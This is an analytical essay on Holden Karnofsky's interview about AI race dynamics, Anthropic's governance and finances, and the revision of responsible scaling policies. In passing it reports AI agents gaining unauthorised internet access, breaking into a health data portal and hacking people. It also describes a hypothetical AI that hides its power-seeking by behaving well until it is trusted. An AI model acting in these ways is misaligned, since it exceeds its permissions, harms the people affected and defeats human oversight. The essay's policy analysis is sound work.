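Wiblin also suggested that company leaders might be more afraid than they admit. Karnofsky agreed that some people hide their views, but said that if everyone suddenly told the truth, "it would change almost nothing." He thought some people who privately claim to want a slowdown may not mean it. He said he would be astonished if Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or China's AI developers secretly thought as he does.

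Jacob Coxon, who did pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. His account supports Wiblin's suspicion that they are afraid, but it doesn't show that they would slow down if others did, and it isn't evidence about the people Karnofsky named.

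### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some work in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that OpenAI would pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it later halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

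On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela Amodei's brother, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to announce a delay of his own. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. The company also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

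These pauses count against the idea that the companies care only about winning, since each gave up time for safety. But a company might pause to fix its own problem regardless of what its rivals do. To contradict Karnofsky, a company would have to slow down because a rival had, or credibly offer to slow down if others would. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presented its pause as a response to the other. By 5 December, no rival had shown signs of slowing in response to Anthropic's delay, though after five days it was too soon to tell.

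Anthropic's six-week delay probably gained little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That fits Karnofsky's view that one company acting alone can't slow AI much. It also suggests that Anthropic sacrificed less than the length of the delay implies.

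Anthropic's statements about slowing down with other labs are better evidence against Karnofsky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October stock-market filing as saying that, apart from embedding outside evaluators, it would limit the pace of frontier development only if the whole industry did. A company that will slow down with others but not alone has the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. A month later, however, Anthropic took a modest step alone.

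According to Zarkesh, several companies have now publicly called for pacing. Zarkesh also saw a "true olive branch" in OpenAI's November decision to publish how well its base models predict text. Companies normally guard these figures closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would do the same. Zarkesh added that OpenAI might expect a pacing agreement based on this measure to work in its favor. Karnofsky's description of the race therefore looks less accurate for OpenAI and Anthropic than it did in 2025, though it may still be accurate for other developers.

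Zarkesh worries that Anthropic will find it hard to take up such offers. The company justifies pushing ahead partly by saying that it can't trust anyone else to lead. Judging its competitors more charitably would weaken that argument, so it has a reason to keep thinking badly of them.

Amodei defended the company in October in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Calvin had listed signs that Anthropic was racing, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up its own research. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei considered these ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. Amodei argued that a race to the top works far better when the company leading it is at the frontier, and he listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters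 on biology. These show that Anthropic will pay for safety, but they don't rebut the charge that staying at the frontier makes everyone else go faster.

### The family's stake

Wiblin raised the possibility that money distorts the judgment of people at Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's family had a stake worth tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. The filing showed a far larger stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, used the price from the last private funding round to value the 241 million shares of Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, at $14.2 billion. Her total includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to Karnofsky, which would be worth about $15.6 million at the same price, before the cost of exercising the options.

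Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and later fell toward $1 trillion. Her stake would have been worth about $25 billion at the first figure and $14 billion at the second, by Lichtenberg's method. The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. This makes personal comfort a weaker motive, but someone who wants to do good with money still has a reason to want more of it.

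Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also shows how much power comes with the family's position. The seven founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In the interview, Karnofsky called the trust an ongoing experiment and said he had become less positive about unusual governance structures, because they can go wrong in unexpected ways and cause a backlash.

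Karnofsky called the worry about money "totally legitimate" and told listeners not to trust him. He said he has never cared much about money but didn't expect anyone to take his word for it. He said people should check whether his arguments make sense, as they should with anyone, since ideology and personal history distort judgment too. In his view, AI companies can do a lot of good without having pure motives.

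This answer works when outsiders can check the argument. Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, had helped set that standard at the foundation. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that the foundation's AI research team wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow its views and then accept them or show where they went wrong, even if those readers didn't trust its staff. Karnofsky's case for cheap safeguards can meet that standard, because researchers can publish the safeguards' costs and test results.

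His claim about what rivals want is much harder to check. He rests it partly on being "reasonably well positioned" to know what the big players say in different settings, and outsiders can't observe that. It is also the claim that makes his employer's strategy look necessary, so a conflict of interest could do the most damage here.

### Where safety staff should work

Wiblin asked whether people worried about AI should instead join the most reckless company where they could be happy and productive, so that they could notice dangerous decisions and argue for the least burdensome precautions. In reply, Karnofsky pointed to "Ten people on the inside," a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research about how much a handful of safety-minded employees can achieve at a company.

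He called this a legitimate model but stood by his rule that eight or nine in ten people should join the most responsible company they can find. He thinks people often do better work among colleagues who share their aims than when they have to fight for every precaution. Sending most safety staff to the worst companies would also undo the race to the top. He also had the impression that people who had joined a company because it needed them more tended to end up disappointed.

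Wiblin wanted every company to have at least a few people who could argue for good techniques, and would let the rest go where they did their best work. The two positions are closer than they sound, because if there were 500 such people, one or two in ten would be 50 to 100, enough to put ten in each of five to ten companies. But if those jobs are as unpleasant as Karnofsky suggests, it would be hard to persuade anyone to take them.

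Karnofsky's other argument creates a problem for his own side. He has seen companies move capabilities researchers into safety when their safety staff leave, so a safety researcher who joins a reckless company may just free someone there to work on capabilities. The same could happen at Anthropic. Zarkesh credits the company with recently moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety, so people there can switch. If Anthropic would otherwise have moved a capabilities researcher to safety, hiring someone new for the role adds less to safety and does more to speed up capabilities work.

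Carlsmith's move to Anthropic shows how concentrating safety researchers in AI companies can leave fewer independent analysts outside them. Carlsmith had led the foundation's research team on AI and written about AIs that seek power, and now helps design Claude's character and the document that describes how it should behave. Karnofsky considers this work very important, since AIs may one day do most of the world's intellectual labor. Carlsmith wrote the post only in a personal capacity, but showed it to the communications staff of both organizations before publishing it.

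### Anthropic's voice on regulation

Wiblin said that Anthropic tends to advocate mild, uncontroversial laws and doesn't push hard even for those. Karnofsky mostly declined to take a position, because he isn't on the company's policy team. He said that asking for a law does not reliably make it more likely to pass. As an example, he cited a short period when many people in AI safety wanted the government to license AI developers. He thinks Anthropic's support would not have produced a licensing system and would have badly damaged the company's credibility.

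If political will changes dramatically, Karnofsky expects the cause to be new scientific evidence of risk or an incident people can understand, more than further speeches. Concern about AI surged in 2026, and Lichtenberg notes that a White House meeting with technology executives followed in late September. Australia's government learned that month of the OpenAI agent's break-in at its health data portal, the kind of incident Karnofsky had in mind. But Coxon's resignation made headlines around the world the same month, and Coxon was mainly speaking out, so the timing doesn't show whether that or the break-in mattered more.

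Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) thinks in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that companies owe the public more than caution. He isn't sure whether it can be moral to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. He faults Dario Amodei for changing the subject when a television interviewer asked whether AI could kill everyone. Karnofsky says he constantly tells people how frightening the situation is and it seems to have little effect, but Amodei, as head of one of the world's most valuable companies, has a much larger audience.

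Anthropic has influenced regulation through work on legislation as well as speeches. It played a key role in passing SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But in October 2026, someone leaked a federal bill the company had drafted. Mowshowitz judged the bill stronger in some ways than an existing proposal and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

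Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is stating what it wants, and that the draft was a poor starting point for negotiation. Karnofsky's doubt about the value of speaking out doesn't resolve this criticism, because a draft bill can shape a law even if the public never hears of it.

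## Safety commitments that companies revise

Karnofsky helped invent the responsible scaling policy (RSP), the kind of safety policy that most frontier AI companies now have, and in 2026 he led the rewriting of Anthropic's. "Scaling" means making models more capable, through more computing power or better methods. Other companies call their versions preparedness frameworks or frontier safety frameworks.

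The idea dates from 2023, when Karnofsky noticed that AI companies wanted to look responsible and might therefore make voluntary commitments. He worked on a format with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and METR, then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Christiano with much of the content and design, and Karnofsky with help on framing and language.

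METR illustrated the idea with biological weapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory steps for making such a weapon, its developer would have to prevent all users from getting that help and stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it could not prevent users from getting the help, it would not release the model, even to its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security was good enough.

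### Changes as the limits came near

Critics charge that companies won trust by promising to stop if their protections fell short, then weakened the promises as their models approached the limits. Wiblin raised this worry on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 with Nick Joseph, an Anthropic cofounder who heads its model training. Joseph defended Anthropic's policy on the grounds that it put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams, since the company couldn't release a model or earn money from it until the protections were ready. He said someone on a safety team asked him every week when the next level of danger would arrive.

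Wiblin objected that commercial pressure might lead companies to weaken their policies, and that nobody had yet invented some of the protections they would need. Joseph agreed that the policy relied on people carrying it out in good faith, and said that strict requirements would ultimately need regulation. He warned that a company could lose credibility if it had to change a commitment that was too precise.

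Anthropic's policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Until October 2024, early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own would have automatically triggered ASL-3 protections. The company then changed the policy so that such signs would lead to more testing instead. It also lengthened the time between full rounds of tests from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to have tests for the next level ready by the time it reached the current one.

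The change that best fits the critics' charge is a footnote amendment that Anthropic made on 14 May 2025. Under the amendment, its ASL-3 security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders or by any insider whom a foreign state had compromised. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders. Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into effect the same month.

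Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one. This is a reasonable account of the threat, but Karnofsky later gave another reason to doubt the stricter reading of the standard. He thought Anthropic could not realistically have stopped skilled employees with authorized access in the time it had. It is hard to tell how much of the revision was made because the standard was mistaken and how much because it was difficult to meet.

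### What the escape clause allowed

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky answered that people had misunderstood what RSPs were for. He said he and METR wanted a public standard that a company would be embarrassed to miss, so that it would work harder on protections. They also wanted to give regulators a prototype. They never meant RSPs mainly as promises of a unilateral pause, in which one company stops while its rivals continue.

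Karnofsky said METR's original materials had an escape clause that let a company go ahead if rivals were going ahead with equally capable models and equally poor protections, provided it was open about the situation and met some other criteria. He believed several companies had since made unreasonable commitments, partly because they hadn't thought them through, and that they should revise those commitments.

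METR's post contains an escape clause. But Anthropic's first policy, which took effect a week before the post appeared, had a much narrower exception (Anthropic, 2023).

| | METR's proposal | Anthropic's first policy |
|---|---|---|
| When the exception applies | Other developers' continued scaling poses unacceptably high risks | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless scaling is about to cause a global catastrophe |
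| What the company must do first | Exhaust other ways to prevent the risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation | Consult governments |
| What it may then do | Keep scaling in some scenarios, while working with authorities to limit everyone | Loosen its restrictions substantially, if AI would help in the defense |
| Whom it must tell | Employees, the board and state authorities, in plain terms | The public, as far as possible |

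An ordinary competitor with weak protections could meet METR's condition but would be unlikely to meet Anthropic's. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" or delay releases whenever its protections fell behind its models. It said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also said it would not lower a model's safety level because other companies' models were just as dangerous, since doing so could start a race to the bottom.

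Anthropic also advertised its commitment to pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement welcoming the British government's support for responsible scaling policies (RSPs), called the commitment perhaps the most notable part of the company's own policy. Some supporters also understood RSPs as commitments to pause. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an early post, described how companies would commit to stopping at set capability levels and resuming only after they met safety targets. Two months before Karnofsky's interview, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

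Karnofsky is right about METR's proposal, although pausing was a bigger part of it than he suggested. METR expected its policies to halt development if dangerous capabilities appeared, and wrote that a company might commit to an indefinite pause if its AI could automate AI research. But METR's clause doesn't excuse Anthropic, which made a stronger promise. Anthropic reserved the right to change its policy with the board's approval, but told readers to expect mostly incremental changes. Karnofsky, who was not at the company in 2023, later accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that its commitments were binding.

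Karnofsky had hoped that companies would treat these policies like products, releasing an early version and improving it often. Instead, people saw revisions as a betrayal, and he admitted that he and METR had not foreseen how painful changing a commitment would become. Joseph's warning about credibility shows that someone at Anthropic had foreseen at least part of the problem.

### Evidence that the policies changed behavior

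Karnofsky gave two examples of an RSP forcing a company to act. Immediately after Anthropic adopted its policy, its security team said it needed more staff to meet the requirements, and it got them. The policy also pushed the company to finish its protections against chemical and biological weapons. These protections were ready in May 2025, when Anthropic decided it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

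Constitutional Classifiers were only part of that second effort. Staff had to build the filters into Anthropic's products, handle complaints when they blocked harmless requests, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and ensure that partners selling the models ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and some disagreed about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks a busy company would have neglected some of the work without a public goal that its leaders supported.

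The evidence comes from people at Anthropic, and nobody can observe what the company would have done without the policy. Still, the account is specific, and some of it counts against Karnofsky's side. He is unsure whether the weapons protections were worth all the effort. He also worries that the security standard drew too much attention to the theft of weights and away from duller improvements that would help against many kinds of attack.

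The higher safety levels worked much less well. Staff generally understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect was similar. The goals seemed so remote that they no longer created urgency. Admitting that a model had crossed the threshold could have greatly damaged the company, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, lists this incentive among the company's reasons for rewriting the policy.

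Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but the judgments were getting harder. On 10 February 2026, the company decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a lower threshold, for automating entry-level AI research. It said this was increasingly difficult to rule out and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the model's risk of sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

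A company that assesses its own safety will be tempted to cheat if a bad result carries a heavy penalty. Anthropic removed much of that penalty. It could instead have kept the penalty and had outsiders do the assessment, although Karnofsky thought the penalty itself was a mistake.

### When he would pause

When Wiblin asked listeners for questions, the most popular by far was what capabilities would make Anthropic stop developing AGI and ask others to stop too. Karnofsky answered only for himself and did not try to be consistent with the RSP. He would not use a capability threshold. However powerful an AI was, he would see no good reason to pause if there was a strong case that it wasn't trying to take over and would do more good than harm.

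Karnofsky would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it wanted to. In that case, he said, "I don't want to be a part of this," and he would have the company turn to safety research. If he couldn't tell whether an AI was able or willing to take over, he would ask policy staff and people who knew the other companies what a pause would achieve. It might persuade governments and other companies to act, or it might make Anthropic look ridiculous while the race continued.

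A dangerous AI might never trigger Karnofsky's clearest condition for pausing. Earlier in the interview, he said that the best strategy for an AI seeking power might be to do nothing wrong, be as helpful as possible, and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. He doubted that researchers would have convincing evidence against an AI that never misbehaved. So the most dangerous model could easily end up in the uncertain category, where the decision depends on politics.

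That uncertainty can also last a long time. More than nine months after Anthropic put its weapons protections into effect, and after it had paid for a large randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concluded that a company will probably lose confidence that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone else that they are dangerous. This is a good argument against expecting a pause to raise the alarm, but it also means that, on his approach, a company could go on for years with models it can't show to be safe.

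### Whether to trust an AI company

Wiblin said that many people felt burned by OpenAI, which in his view had lived up to perhaps 40% of its early promises, and feared that Anthropic would disappoint them too. Karnofsky told listeners not to rest their trust on any single promise or governance mechanism, because AI changes quickly and a company may later decide that a promise was a mistake. He said he wouldn't make such promises if he ran an AI company.

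Karnofsky suggested judging a company by everything it has done, especially how it has made decisions, and comparing it with its competitors. He said that people who can't do that should trust no AI company, but that they could still do useful safety work. He thinks outsiders can learn enough from the news, though he admitted that knowing Anthropic's founders extremely well gives him an advantage.

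The advice is sensible for someone choosing an employer. But it undercuts his theory of how RSPs work, because a company will be embarrassed to miss a public standard only if people take the standard seriously. It also makes Anthropic harder to hold to account, since outsiders can check whether it kept a specific promise more easily than they can agree on its whole record.

### What replaced the promise to pause

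Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. The new version includes most of what he had asked for in the interview. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do. It has moved its account of what would keep risks low into a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which regulators could borrow. For future models, it asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained instead of listing specific controls.

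The new policy also requires two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals meant to be ambitious but achievable, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. Karnofsky compared this approach to a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record. A Risk Report assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including those it uses only internally, and outsiders must review the report in some circumstances.

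An early update suggests that the goals are at least achievable. By 2 April, less than six weeks later, Anthropic had met two of them by launching its experimental security projects and completing an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is an easy goal, however, and the company replaced it with more detailed ones. Only harder goals, and some that Anthropic is tempted to drop, will show whether a roadmap can push the company as the old policy did.

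The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still commits the company to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
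- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their protections, and delay if it has to.

Neither commitment applies when a less careful rival is close behind, the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Karnofsky expected commitments of this kind to do little good or harm as written, because a company can rarely know how well its rivals are protected.

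Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem" for the change. It argued that if careful companies paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Karnofsky put more weight on flaws in the old policy's design. He still denied that the race was a coordination problem, although he had conceded to Wiblin that if every leading company had an RSP and went ahead only because the others might, those companies should be able to solve that together.

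In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treated the revision as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Another critic recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to, but made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments had seemed consistent. Someone else disagreed, pointing to Karnofsky's report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

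Karnofsky replied that no frontier company would have paused for long on its own because of such a policy, so it was better to admit this early than to abandon the promise at the last moment. Regulators might conclude that the companies' recommendations were empty talk, or that safety couldn't be left to the companies, and he thought there was truth in both conclusions. If he is right, the old promise was misleading while it lasted, which supports the critics' complaint about how Anthropic won trust.

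Revision has become easier. Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026, though not every change loosened it. In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees. It also revised its threshold for automated research so that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were all that kept progress from slowing down.

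### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October, Calvin and Amodei argued over Anthropic's record much as Karnofsky had recommended. Mowshowitz reports nine complaints from Calvin, two of them about safety policies. One was that version 3 had given up the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. The other was that Anthropic had been the first company to write a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its RSP, with no binding rules on how it used models internally.

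Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three other matters on the list better, including its leaked draft bill and a letter to Congress attributing incidents of Claude hacking people to a misconfiguration. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), the costly safety measures Amodei cited also included holding back the Mythos model for four months and refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

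Mowshowitz agreed that the items on Amodei's list were large sacrifices for Anthropic, but thought that other considerations had forced it to make several of them. The exchange gave readers plenty of information but no agreed way to weigh it. Readers also cannot tell from a list of past sacrifices what the company will do when its protections fall short and a rival is about to overtake it, which the original policy had specified.

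Anthropic has since made a small new unilateral commitment. When it delayed training its next model in November, it said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Karnofsky prefers modest, achievable promises like this one. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares it to a driver slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe thing to do is stop.
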